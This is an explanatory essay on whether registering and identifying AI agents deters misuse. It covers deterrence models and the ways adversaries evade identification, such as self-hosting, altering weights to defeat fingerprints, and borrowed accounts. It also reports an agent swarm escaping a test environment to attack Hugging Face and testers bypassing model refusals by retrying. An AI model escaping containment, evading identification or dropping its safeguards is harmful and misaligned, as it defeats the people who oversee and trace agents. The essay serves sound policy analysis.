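# Whether identifying AI systems can deter misuse, and how adversaries evade identification

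## What it means to identify an AI system, and what registration schemes require

Identifying an AI system means establishing which system it is, where it came from or who is responsible for it. Societies already do this for many things that can cause harm out of their owner's sight. Cars have licence plates, aircraft have tail numbers, and banks ask for proof of identity before opening an account. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little supervision. In 2026 China published a national standard that extends identification to these agents, and bills in Estonia and the United States would do something similar. A registration scheme is a rule or programme that records AI models, agents or the people behind them in a register and links each to a responsible party.

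Supporters give two reasons for such schemes. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that attributing an agent's actions to a human or other legal entity can help strangers trust the agent and can discourage misuse. The first reason is fairly easy to accept. A shop that wants to sell to agents and the customers who send them both gain if the shop can tell whose agent has arrived, so both have a motive to cooperate. Somebody planning a fraud has a motive to avoid being identified, so whether identification deters misuse depends largely on how difficult or disadvantageous it is to stay out of the register.

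An agent has a developer, a deployer and an operator, though one company or person may fill more than one of these roles. The developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system for users. The operator is the person or organisation the system acts for. OpenAI, for example, is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, because it trains the models and runs them for the public. The operator of a ChatGPT agent is whoever gave it the task.

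### Model, instance, operator and output

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case that shows how much depends on what is identified. A user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, possibly on different deployers' services, and each sub-agent calls victims through a telephone company. Suppose one victim records a call and takes the recording to the police.

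As a model's output, the recording can contain a watermark, a statistical signal that someone with the key can detect. If the police find a watermark in the voice, they learn that a machine generated it and perhaps which company's speech generator produced it, but not who ordered the call. They may not even learn which model wrote the script, since one model can write the words and another can speak them. In a comparison of existing identity systems, Chan and colleagues note that watermarks are meant to show that content came from AI and contain no information about the particular system. A deployer could include an ID in the watermark, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how well such watermarks would withstand a user's attempts to remove them.

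The script comes from a model, a set of trained parameters (also called weights) that many people may be using at once. A model fingerprint is a natural or planted feature of a model's weights or answers by which someone can recognise the model. Researchers rate a fingerprint by its verification rate, the share of tests that correctly recognise a fingerprinted model, and an attack on it by the attack success rate, the share of tests that fail after an adversary has intervened. The police could rarely run such a test from one recorded call. If they could, and the fingerprint matched an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run, everyone who ever downloaded it would be a suspect. If the model ran only on its developer's own servers, the suspects would be the developer's customers, who number in the millions for a popular model.

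An instance is one running copy of an AI system, with its own user and history, such as a single chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. If the telephone company had logged which instance placed the call, the police could ask the deployer to shut that instance down and search its history. But to trace the instance's label to a person, the police would need the deployer's customer records, which identify the customer only by the name they gave.

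A court would want to identify the operator, but a name alone doesn't establish what happened. Police who suspect a man of running phone scams still have to show that his agent placed a particular call. He may claim that a third party had hijacked the agent, which is hard to rebut without the instance's history. His name also wouldn't help a developer find out which version of which model read out the fraudulent script.

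*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, defines identity binding as authenticating a person's legal identity and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds. A bank or deployer can authenticate its customers through know-your-customer checks, which verify legal identity before or during service, but this does not help the victim of a call that carries no trace of which customer's agent placed it. Some online services do not authenticate legal identity and can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous user.

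As an example of a link, Chan and colleagues describe tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person controlling it. In its strong form, such a tag would be a credential, a cryptographically checkable statement that an agent or account belongs to a named or vouched-for party. The identity need not be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, or the credential could confirm only that a real person is responsible. Chan and colleagues treat certification separately. A certificate supports a claim about an agent's behaviour or properties, such as which tools it can reach, and an agent can behave well without being linked to any particular person.

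### An ID for each instance

Most identifiers in use today do not identify a particular instance of an AI system. An API token, the code a program presents when it calls an online service, identifies a user or device to that service only, so an agent that loses its token at one company can start afresh at another. A user account does not distinguish between agents run by the same person. A request may include the name of the AI system that sent it, but any attacker can copy a name. In 2024, Chan and colleagues gave these gaps as their reason for proposing a new kind of ID.

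Their ID contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to the instance. In the simplest version, it is a code shared by all instances of the system, followed by a code for the particular instance. If a customer fine-tunes the model, changing its weights by training it further on new data, the system code also changes and links back to the original. Attributes are any other information relevant to the instance, stored in the ID or linked from it. For a first implementation, they tentatively suggest a system card (the published description of a system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instances that created this one or that it created.

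In the scam case, each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone company, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the company goes to the police, who take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if they need one for the logs. The police then follow the family links from child to parent until they reach the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues note that police could already ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses, provided the telephone company had kept them, so on a conservative view the IDs would only save time in an investigation.

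The design of an ID system determines who may read an ID. Chan and colleagues call the user, the service that the instance calls on and any other agents it deals with primary parties, who would receive the ID during the interaction. Auditors and regulators are secondary parties, who would get it later from records or from someone who had received it. Different readers could see different information. A customer's legal identity might be appropriate only for government authorities. A user's instructions might contain private details as well as a jailbreak, an input meant to make a system break its safety rules, and in that case the deployer could disclose only whether a jailbreak is present. These limits may not last, because a data breach or a legal investigation can expose an ID to people who were never meant to see it.

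A reader can rely on an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from the author it names and belongs to the instance that presents it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures give some protection against spoofing, which means presenting a false identity or someone else's. The reader also has to trust the author, and a signature doesn't show that the author is trustworthy. An authentic ID may still be wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published at the first release.

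The family links are also weaker than the scam case suggests. If a user copies the text of an old session by hand into a new one, the deployer has no record that the two are related. A user can also run a system at home that combines answers from two deployers' instances, and neither deployer will detect the combined system. A deployer could search a user's sessions for similarities, but Chan and colleagues think this is invasive enough that it may suit only high-stakes domains. They also concede a more basic problem, which is that the scammer can choose a deployer that issues no IDs, or use no deployer at all. They suggest that the telephone company could require an ID before it connects an agent. That works if the company can tell an agent from a human caller, but an agent built to deceive people on the phone will not disclose that it is an agent.

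They therefore recommend only limited experimentation. Deployers could try IDs out, and services could ask for them where agents have a large effect, chiefly when they move significant sums of money or contact people. A financial service might limit how fast an agent without an ID can act, but it should still let the agent in. They are cautious for several reasons. A persistent ID lets outsiders track a user's agent across sites, much as cookies do. If services required IDs, people who run their own systems could be locked out. And where spoofing is possible, a criminal's agent can pose as an innocent person's, so investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

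The precedent they have in mind is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. It became the norm without central enforcement because browsers warned users away from sites that lacked it and a free service called Let's Encrypt issued certificates automatically. This is encouraging for adoption but less so for deterrence, since an HTTPS certificate verifies a website's address, which a fraudster can legitimately own.

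### The schemes of 2026

No government scheme proposed since then follows this design closely. China's is the broadest in ambition. On 26 June 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation released "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection", the country's first national standard on how agents connect with one another. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported that it has seven parts, which range from the overall architecture to the creation of identity codes and the use of tools. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, the aim is a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all AI agents. The declared purposes include improving security across different domains and letting companies use standardised components to bring products to market sooner and more cheaply.

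China issues both compulsory and recommended national standards. Cao does not say which kind this one is, and mentions no check on who is behind an identity code and no penalty for an agent without one. Whether the standard is compulsory matters because a technical standard can specify what an identity code looks like and how one agent reads another's, but a government needs a legal duty and someone to enforce it to make a reluctant operator obtain a code.

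The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* describes a scheme in which people and companies could give their AI agents limited powers instead of access to everything. An agent might be allowed to view data but not change it, to draw up a payment, or to act within a fixed financial limit. By October 2026 the plan was narrower, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Only individuals would be able to register at first, with one agent each, and the government would review the results before going further. An "agent code" would link the agent to a person in a shared register, where authorities could check on whose behalf it was acting.

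The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments to the government, it called the draft incomplete and contradictory and warned that adopting it unchanged could be dangerous. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, told the public broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. Ansper also called for strong authentication and a means of signing, both about as secure as the ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID that Estonians use to prove their identity online. Ansper warned that overall security could fall if an agent had weaker security than that and its user had given it broad authority.

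For example, a register may show that a certain woman has an agent with a certain code. When her bank receives a request with that code, it still has to find out whether her agent sent it. If the agent can prove that it holds a secret key, the bank knows the request came from her agent. If the code is just a number, anyone who learns it can use it, and the official register will then link their requests to the wrong person.

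Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, described a more modest purpose. Daily Baltic reported her as saying that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents their own identities. If that is all the code does, it is a label that honest users attach to their own software, and Ansper's demand looks excessive. But the bill's stated aims go further. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости, the bill is meant both to tell a person's actions from an agent's and to guarantee that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. That guarantee requires the authentication that Cybernetica asked for.

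In *Estonia's Code for AI*, Teige (2026) describes a bill that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a unique agent code. Teige thinks the bill raises a harder question about who authorised a given action. No ministry had approved the draft by the October deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had. The cabinet still approved it on 12 November 2026, but it remained a bill in early December.

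The American proposal is mainly a competition law. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) presented it as a way to open the market for consumer agents. Online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States would have to let people use an agent of their choice to shop, post or change settings for them. In exchange, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent used the platform's interface. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) refers to an FTC registry for "trusted AI agents".

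How much trust a listing would deserve depends on the checks behind it. The U.S. Senate discussion draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let the FTC accept registration by self-attestation, in which a provider declares that it meets the terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, and that clause does not require the provider to wait for the result. A person who runs an agent purely for private use also counts as a provider and must register. The penalties are the most definite of any scheme covered here. The FTC can strike a provider off the register, and a platform can exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or whose provider has not registered. The FTC counts each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine.

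Most duties in the draft protect the user from a disloyal agent. The agent must look after the user's data, avoid profiting at the user's expense and keep real-time records of what it does. It must show those records to the user on request, except any the user has told it to delete. That exception is sensible for a shopper who values privacy, but it would be just as useful to a scammer.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone could yet comply with the draft. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, writes that it calls for reliable records of what an agent did and why, which current techniques cannot supply, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible. Goodman does not consider these problems fatal, because a capable regulator can spur technical progress. But the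 FTC may not be such a regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and Goodman singles out the registration requirement as a provision that may depend on more independence than the FTC still has.

Warner linked the bill to an incident that had just become public. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that a swarm of autonomous agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. The episode shows why it is useful to find out quickly whose agents are attacking, but it does little to support this registry, which would not have listed them. They were running in a developer's test, were not acting for a consumer, and were not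 trying to use an interface made for agents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill was pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and it had not become law by early December.

| | China: agent interconnection standard | Estonia: agent code | United States: AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Published on 26 June | Bill, with cabinet approval of 12 November | Bill in a Senate committee |
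| Who registers | Identity codes for all agents; no report of who must apply | Individuals, one agent each at first | Providers of consumer agents, including people who run their own |
| Compulsory? | No duty reported | No, people may register | Only as a condition of using large platforms' agent interfaces |
| Check | None reported | Authorities can look up the person behind a code | Self-attestation, then evaluation within 180 days |
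| Sanction | None reported | None reported | Removal from the register, loss of access, fines that count each affected user |
| Who stays outside | Depends on whether the standard binds anyone | Companies, further agents, anyone who does not sign up | Agents on smaller services; agents that pose as the user |

Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill in the last entry of the American column does not address an agent that takes control of the user's own browser and deals with a platform as if it were the user. This is a very common way to build an agent. The bill creates a separate access route for agents, with registration and security conditions, and leaves the route for human users unchanged. Honest providers have good reasons to use the agent route, since the platform must keep it open to them and may not favour its own agent. A scam operator is better off using the human route, which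 avoids those conditions.

The schemes also identify different things. China's standard assigns a code to the agent, while Estonia's code links the agent to its operator. The American registry lists the provider, which will usually be the deployer, and leaves identifying users to the platforms. The draft does, however, instruct the FTC to make rules for how a platform can verify that a request is made on a user's behalf. None of the schemes records which model an agent runs on or marks the agent's output. If the scam caller in the earlier example were in Estonia, the police could search the register for the agent's code only if the caller had chosen to register and the agent had shown the code.

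### Those who would rather stay unknown

Some people who do not want to be identified have respectable reasons, such as privacy or distrust of a government. Deterrence is aimed at those planning something harmful, and they have several ways to avoid identification.

Adversaries can avoid deployers by self-hosting, which means running a model on hardware they own or rent. Chan and colleagues left this case to future work, though they suggested that an automated service like Let's Encrypt could issue IDs to people who run their own systems. That would help people who want an ID. People who self-host can also change the model until its fingerprint no longer matches, either by fine-tuning it or by merging, which combines the weights of two or more models of the same architecture. In distillation, someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one without using the original weights.

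Others will prefer a deployer's service, perhaps because its models are better than any they could run themselves, and will look for an account that traces to someone else. A few AI laboratories now check customers' identities, but a person can get around this by buying an account, stealing one or borrowing a friend's. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, since the holder of a valid ID can lend it or use it on someone else's behalf. They expect some holders to hesitate because a borrower can ruin the reputation attached to the ID. A paid stranger who can soon open another account has less reason to hesitate. Still others will have the agent pose as a human visitor or as an agent from a reputable company.

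Evading identification by any of these routes takes money, time or skill, or means giving up capability. Someone might spend a few dollars on a borrowed account, or settle for a much weaker model by self-hosting on a cheap computer. A scheme that determined criminals can escape may still reduce misuse if these obstacles deter less determined people. It may also leave total misuse unchanged and only cause displacement, a shift of misuse to a channel where identification does not reach. Governments that made people register their phones and companies hoped to reduce misuse, but sometimes they only displaced it.

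## How identification could deter misuse

A register can deter a scammer only if someone is likely to use it against them. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an AI system, trace the system to its operator and punish the operator. The scammer also has to expect this beforehand, or it won't affect the decision to run the scam.

### From harm to punishment

The chance of punishment is the product of the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, Nagin breaks down the certainty of ordinary punishment the same way, into the probability of apprehension, then of prosecution, conviction and sanction.

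One weak step can make punishment unlikely, even if the others work well. Suppose, hypothetically, that victims notice and report 80% of scams, investigators trace 90% of the reported scams to an AI system and identify the operator in 90% of those cases, and courts punish half of the identified operators. The chance that a scam leads to punishment is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 32%. If scammers use borrowed accounts, so that investigators identify the real operator in only 5% of traced cases, the chance falls below 2% with the other rates unchanged.

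A register could fix that step, but it would help little if the weak step is a different one. If investigators still trace 90% of systems to their operators and courts punish only 2% of those operators, the overall chance of punishment is about 1.3%. Perfect tracing at both steps would raise it only to 1.6%.

Punishment for online crime is rare. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that the FBI logged more than one million cybercrime complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.87 billion, and calls the enforcement record thin. In Britain, less than 1% of fraud and computer misuse offences lead to a charge or summons, according to figures from The Cyber Helpline reported by the news site DIGIT. This figure does not show which step failed. Registration would help if the police gave up because they could not tell who was responsible. But DIGIT blames a lack of funding and understanding in law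 enforcement, which a register would not fix.

The risk a scammer perceives may also differ from the true risk. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on how people judge the risk of punishment, Tyler (2024) concludes that perceived risk influences behaviour more than true risk does. Authorities can use this to deter people temporarily. In a case Tyler cites, a well-publicised crackdown on drunk driving reduced offences, but they returned to their old level as drivers realised that they were still unlikely to be caught. Launching an AI register could have a similarly temporary effect. Tyler also reports an estimate that risks below about 30% have little or no influence on behaviour. If that is roughly right for AI misuse, the 32% risk in the example is only just high enough to matter, and 2% is far too low.

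### An offender's choice

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice, in which a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, objects that theories of law enforcement have largely ignored what offenders do to avoid getting caught. A model of a register's effects therefore has to include evasion.

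Suppose that an offender would gain G from misusing an AI system and would face a sanction S if punished. They can do one of the following:

- **Misuse the system while identified.** This is worth G − p₁S, where p₁ is the chance of punishment for an identified offender.
- **Evade identification and then misuse the system.** This is worth kG − c − p₂S. Here c is what evasion costs in money, time and effort, and p₂ is the chance of punishment after evading. The remaining term, k, is the share of the gain that survives evasion, since an offender who has to make do with a weaker model may earn less.
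- **Abstain.** This is worth 0.

The offender picks the option worth most, so they abstain only if both kinds of misuse are worth less than zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that G is $10,000, S is $50,000, p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.02, k is 0.8 and c is $500. Misuse while identified is worth G − p₁S = $10,000 − $15,000 = −$5,000. Evasion is worth kG − c − p₂S = $8,000 − $500 − $1,000 = $6,500. The offender therefore evades, so the offence still happens and the offender stays out of the register.

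If k falls to 0.1, evasion loses $500, so the offender abstains. The table gives the break-even point for evasion when only one number changes.

| Number changed | Starting value | Evasion stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| k, share of the gain that survives | 0.8 | below 0.15 |
| c, cost of evasion | $500 | above $7,000 |
| p₂, chance of punishment after evading | 2% | above 15% |
| S, sanction | $50,000 | above $375,000 |
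| p₁, chance of punishment while identified | 30% | at no value |

The last row matters most for a registration scheme. Once p₁ is high enough to make open misuse unprofitable, raising it further has no effect on anyone who can evade identification. Even if a government punished every registered offender, the offender in this row would still make $6,500.

The scheme may nevertheless deter people with less to gain. Suppose that without it everyone faced the 2% chance of punishment, an expected loss of $1,000. Anyone who stood to gain more than that would go ahead. Under the scheme an offender has to evade, which is profitable only if 80% of the gain exceeds $1,500, meaning a gain above $1,875. People who would gain between $1,000 and $1,875 now abstain. Those who would gain more still go ahead, but make a smaller profit.

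Repeat offenders can also spread a one-off cost of evasion over many offences. Stanley (1995), in *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime*, gives the example of a speeding driver. A radar detector costs the same whether its owner speeds once or every day. If a higher fine persuades a driver to buy one, each later trip carries less risk, and the driver may end up speeding more often. Stanley adds that some drivers will give up speeding instead, and that a high enough fine can still deter speeding. In the AI example, if each offence brings in $7,000 and evasion requires a single outlay of $20,000 on equipment, an offender who commits one offence loses $13,000, but one who commits three or more makes a profit.

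A heavier penalty can also encourage concealment, which Sanchirico calls the detection avoidance principle. For example, a longer sentence for securities fraud deters some fraud but gives the remaining fraudsters more reason to cover it up. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the maximum fine is not necessarily the best when offenders can spend resources to reduce their chance of being caught. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extended Malik's model and found that the maximum fine is efficient if avoidance efforts respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity.

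### Certainty and severity

The model above treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a 10% chance of losing $100,000. Becker pointed out that if offenders were indifferent to risk, a state could save money by catching almost none of them and severely punishing those it caught. People with experience of the courts tended to believe that the likelihood of conviction mattered more than the size of the punishment. In Becker's model, that is true only if offenders like taking risks. The theory is consistent with this belief, but evidence is needed to show that it is true.

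Nagin finds that longer sentences have had little deterrent effect. In Florida, offending did not clearly drop when young people turned 18 and faced the harsher adult courts. Heavier federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect either. California's "three strikes" law had a larger effect, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who faced a third strike than among a similar group who did not. But the cost of imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.

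The results for policing are more encouraging. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols in places with a lot of crime, and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension is what deters, since there is almost no evidence on whether making conviction or prison more certain afterwards does. Being caught still has to lead to some unpleasant consequence. In another experiment, the threat of even a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines.

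Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reach a similar view from the economics literature. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Department of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. However, it restates Nagin's earlier work and adds no independent support.

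Mears and Stafford (2025) argue in *Getting Deterrence Right* that certainty, severity and speed work together, so studying one at a time is a mistake, and that researchers still do not know under what conditions legal punishment deters crime. Tyler accepts that certainty matters most but describes the effects as generally weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

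Applying these findings to AI takes some caution, because much of the best evidence concerns police officers on streets. Nagin thinks officers deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops a crime from happening, and that better investigation afterwards probably does little to raise the risk of being caught. A register mostly improves investigation afterwards, whereas a telephone company that checks an agent's credential before connecting a call is closer to a sentinel.

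The deterrent effect of policing also depends on the type of crime. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. According to an account Nagin cites, robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed much less. AI scams are a form of fraud, so the results from street policing may well overstate what identification could achieve.

Automation complicates the comparison further, because a risk that looks negligible for each offence may be substantial over a whole campaign. If an agent makes 1,000 scam calls, each with an independent 0.1% chance of leading the police to its operator, the operator has about a 63% chance of being caught, but may have collected most of the money by then.

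### Blocking and slowing misuse

A service can deny access to an agent without knowing who runs it, whereas punishment requires identifying a person. Chan and colleagues describe another hypothetical case, in which an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Because the agent has given each forum its ID, the forums can block it and notify the deployer, which can shut it down. Friction, such as a waiting period for new accounts or a limit on calls per hour, is a milder measure that lets a scammer continue, but more slowly or at greater expense.

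In the choice model, denial of access mostly reduces k and friction mostly raises c. The worked example suggests why denial may be more effective. A bank that refuses payments from agents without credentials could remove most of the gain from a scam that depends on them, whereas few forms of friction would cost a scammer $7,000 per offence. Denial also avoids the slow and unreliable last step of the chain, since no court has to act. However, it shuts out honest people who lack a credential.

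Blocking an account hurts its owner only as much as the account is worth, so if a replacement costs a few dollars, a ban amounts to a small fee. Techdirt's *How To Bell The AI Cat?* argues that rules need a long-lived entity to bear the consequences of breaking them, and that most platforms settle for stopping a transaction or banning an account. Platforms tend to trust an account more the longer it behaves well, so some attackers create "sleeper" accounts, which behave normally until the attacker is ready to sacrifice them. Generative AI makes this easier because it can imitate an ordinary user for months.

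### Displacement

Where evasion is still worthwhile, misuse can move to systems outside an identification scheme, making the scheme look more successful than it is. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that registration cuts scams on registered services from 1,000 a month to 400, while scams that use self-hosted models rise from 200 to 700. The registered services could accurately report a 60% fall, but total scams would have fallen only about 8%, from 1,200 to 1,100. Distinguishing deterrence from this kind of displacement requires counting misuse outside the scheme, where it is hardest to observe.

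Misuse can also shift to other offences or other people. Becker notes that offenders substitute one crime for another depending on the risks. Tyler observes that when police jail a drug dealer, another easily takes over, and cites an estimate that locking up offenders reduces crime by only about 6%. Banning one scam operation could likewise leave more victims for its competitors.

Research on policing offers some evidence that deterring crime in one place does not simply move it elsewhere. Nagin describes a review of nine evaluations of extra policing in high-crime places, which found no material displacement of crime to the immediate surroundings and, in some cases, a fall in crime there too. But a burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to travel and learn its streets, while a scammer can switch to another AI service in minutes. The policing results are therefore weak evidence that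 AI misuse would not move to other services.

Displacement has mixed effects. Scammers who move to a weaker model may deceive fewer people, which lowers k in the choice model. But they may also move from a deployer that keeps logs to a system that keeps none, so investigators lose evidence they would have had without the scheme.

### Who has something to lose

Adversaries differ greatly in what they can spend on evasion and what they risk if it fails. The amounts in the table are rough orders of magnitude for illustration.

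| Adversary | Can spend on evasion | Can lose if identified |
|---|---|---|
| Careless users | Almost nothing, and see no need to | Account, compensation to victims |
| Casual abusers | A few dollars and an evening | Account, job, reputation |
| Organised fraudsters | Thousands of dollars, spread over many offences | Income and equipment, and liberty if the police can reach them |
| Well-funded companies | Millions of dollars | Contracts, licences, assets, executives' careers |
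| States | Nearly whatever they choose | Diplomatic standing, trade |

Casual abusers are the most plausible targets for deterrence because they usually have an account in their own name and little willingness to set up another means of access. They may also fear exposure more than a fine. Nagin notes that the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social standing can be far worse than the formal penalty, and that an arrest alone may cause both. However, Tyler reports that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes but not for expressive ones or those committed in the heat of the moment. Someone who makes a humiliating fake image of a former partner in a rage may not consider the risk at all.

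Careless users do not intend harm, so the choice model hardly describes them. The prospect of liability might make some of them supervise their agents better. For the rest, identification helps mainly by letting somebody contact them or stop the agent.

Organised fraudsters weigh costs against profits, so they can in principle be deterred. But they can spread the cost of evasion over many offences, and many work from countries whose police will not pursue them. Focused deterrence, in which the police warn known groups directly that further violence will bring every available sanction, has worked against organised offenders. The review *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* combined 50 controlled evaluations and found 23% less crime in the groups that received it. Nagin is more cautious, and says that modest estimates have replaced the striking early ones for one celebrated programme. The police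 can warn only offenders they have identified, so for fraudsters who remain unknown, denying access is more promising than making threats.

Well-funded companies can afford almost any evasion, but they also have a lot to lose, so they should be among the easier adversaries to deter where a court can reach their assets. They may still conceal evidence instead of behaving well. Sanchirico gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that destroyed documents about its client Enron just before the financial regulator began an investigation. A jury convicted the firm in 2002, but the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions. Similarly, a company that misuses AI could register under its real name but hide who ordered the misuse.

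States are the least likely to be deterred by a customer register. Law enforcement data from Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, show that arrests are the usual response to hacking and extortion, while sanctions appear mainly in cases of espionage and state-aligned activity. Deterring a state therefore depends on whether the victim's government is willing to blame another government. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, has only an unreliable signal of who was responsible, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions that experts attributed to the Chinese government, although rogue civilians could have carried them out or another country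 could have planted a false trail. According to Kellogg Insight, the model implies that better identification of attackers is not enough by itself.

### Do only honest people register?

The common objection that criminals will not register is largely true of people who already plan a fraud, but less true of casual abusers, who often register for a legitimate purpose and are tempted later. By then the deployer has their details, and becoming anonymous would take some effort.

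When honest agents register, dishonest ones can become easier to find. Suppose that a service deals with one million agents, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that 95% of the honest agents register while none of the malicious ones do. The malicious share is one in 1,000 among all agents, but about one in 51 among the 50,950 that remain unregistered. If the service inspects 10,000 unregistered agents at random, it can expect to find 196 malicious ones, compared with 10 if it inspected the same number without the scheme. In terms of the model, registration has raised p₂, the chance of punishment after evading, or at least the chance of being blocked. A missing credential is still poor evidence of guilt, because about 98% of the unregistered agents are honest.

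This works only if most honest operators register, so a small voluntary scheme like Estonia's would provide little of the benefit. It also fails if malicious agents can borrow credentials, because the service would then mistake them for registered agents. The service must also be able to tell agents from people. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could ask for an ID from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish humans from software, but they concede that software is getting better at passing such tests. If the 1,000 malicious agents can pass as human on a service with ten million human visitors, the service would have to inspect about 10,000 visitors without credentials to find one malicious agent.

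## Running a model outside any registered service

Most identification schemes depend on a deployer to issue IDs, keep customer records and answer police inquiries. Someone who self-hosts has no deployer, a situation Chan and colleagues call decentralised operation. The term covers people who run a model on their own computer and people who rent a machine from a cloud company. An investigator can ask the cloud company to name its customer, but has no such company to ask when the model runs on a home computer.

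### What disappears and what stays visible

A scammer who uses a deployer's service has an account there, so the deployer can log the scammer's instructions, filter out harmful requests, and shut the agent off when victims complain. If the scammer downloads an open-weight model instead, the deployer can do none of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

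A downloaded model keeps one safeguard, its training to refuse harmful requests, and will still refuse some of them. But AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes users removing safety controls from downloaded models. Removing this training is sometimes unnecessary. When AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by trying again a few times. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, allow it to help agents develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

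A model that writes text on a disconnected computer leaves no trace that an outsider could find, but an agent that phones victims relies on companies that keep records. The internet provider knows which subscriber was using a network address, the telephone company has call and billing records, and the bank can see where the money went. A scammer who rents hardware also leaves a payment record with the cloud company. These records rarely show which model was running, and encryption hides the content of most traffic, but police caught fraudsters with such records long before AI. In the earlier choice model, self-hosting lowers p₂, the chance of punishment after evading, but not to zero.

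### The hardware a model needs

A model's weights have to fit in memory while it runs. Their size is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits (half a byte). Storing parameters at lower precision, known as quantisation, makes the model somewhat less accurate. The computer also needs memory for the text the model is working on, which can add many gigabytes for an agent with a long history.

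The best open-weight models are much larger than this. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The table applies the formula to models of several sizes. The last column is based only on the memory needed for the weights. It uses gaming cards with 24 GB and data-centre accelerators with 80 GB, which is a common size, though newer accelerators hold more.

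| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A good laptop |
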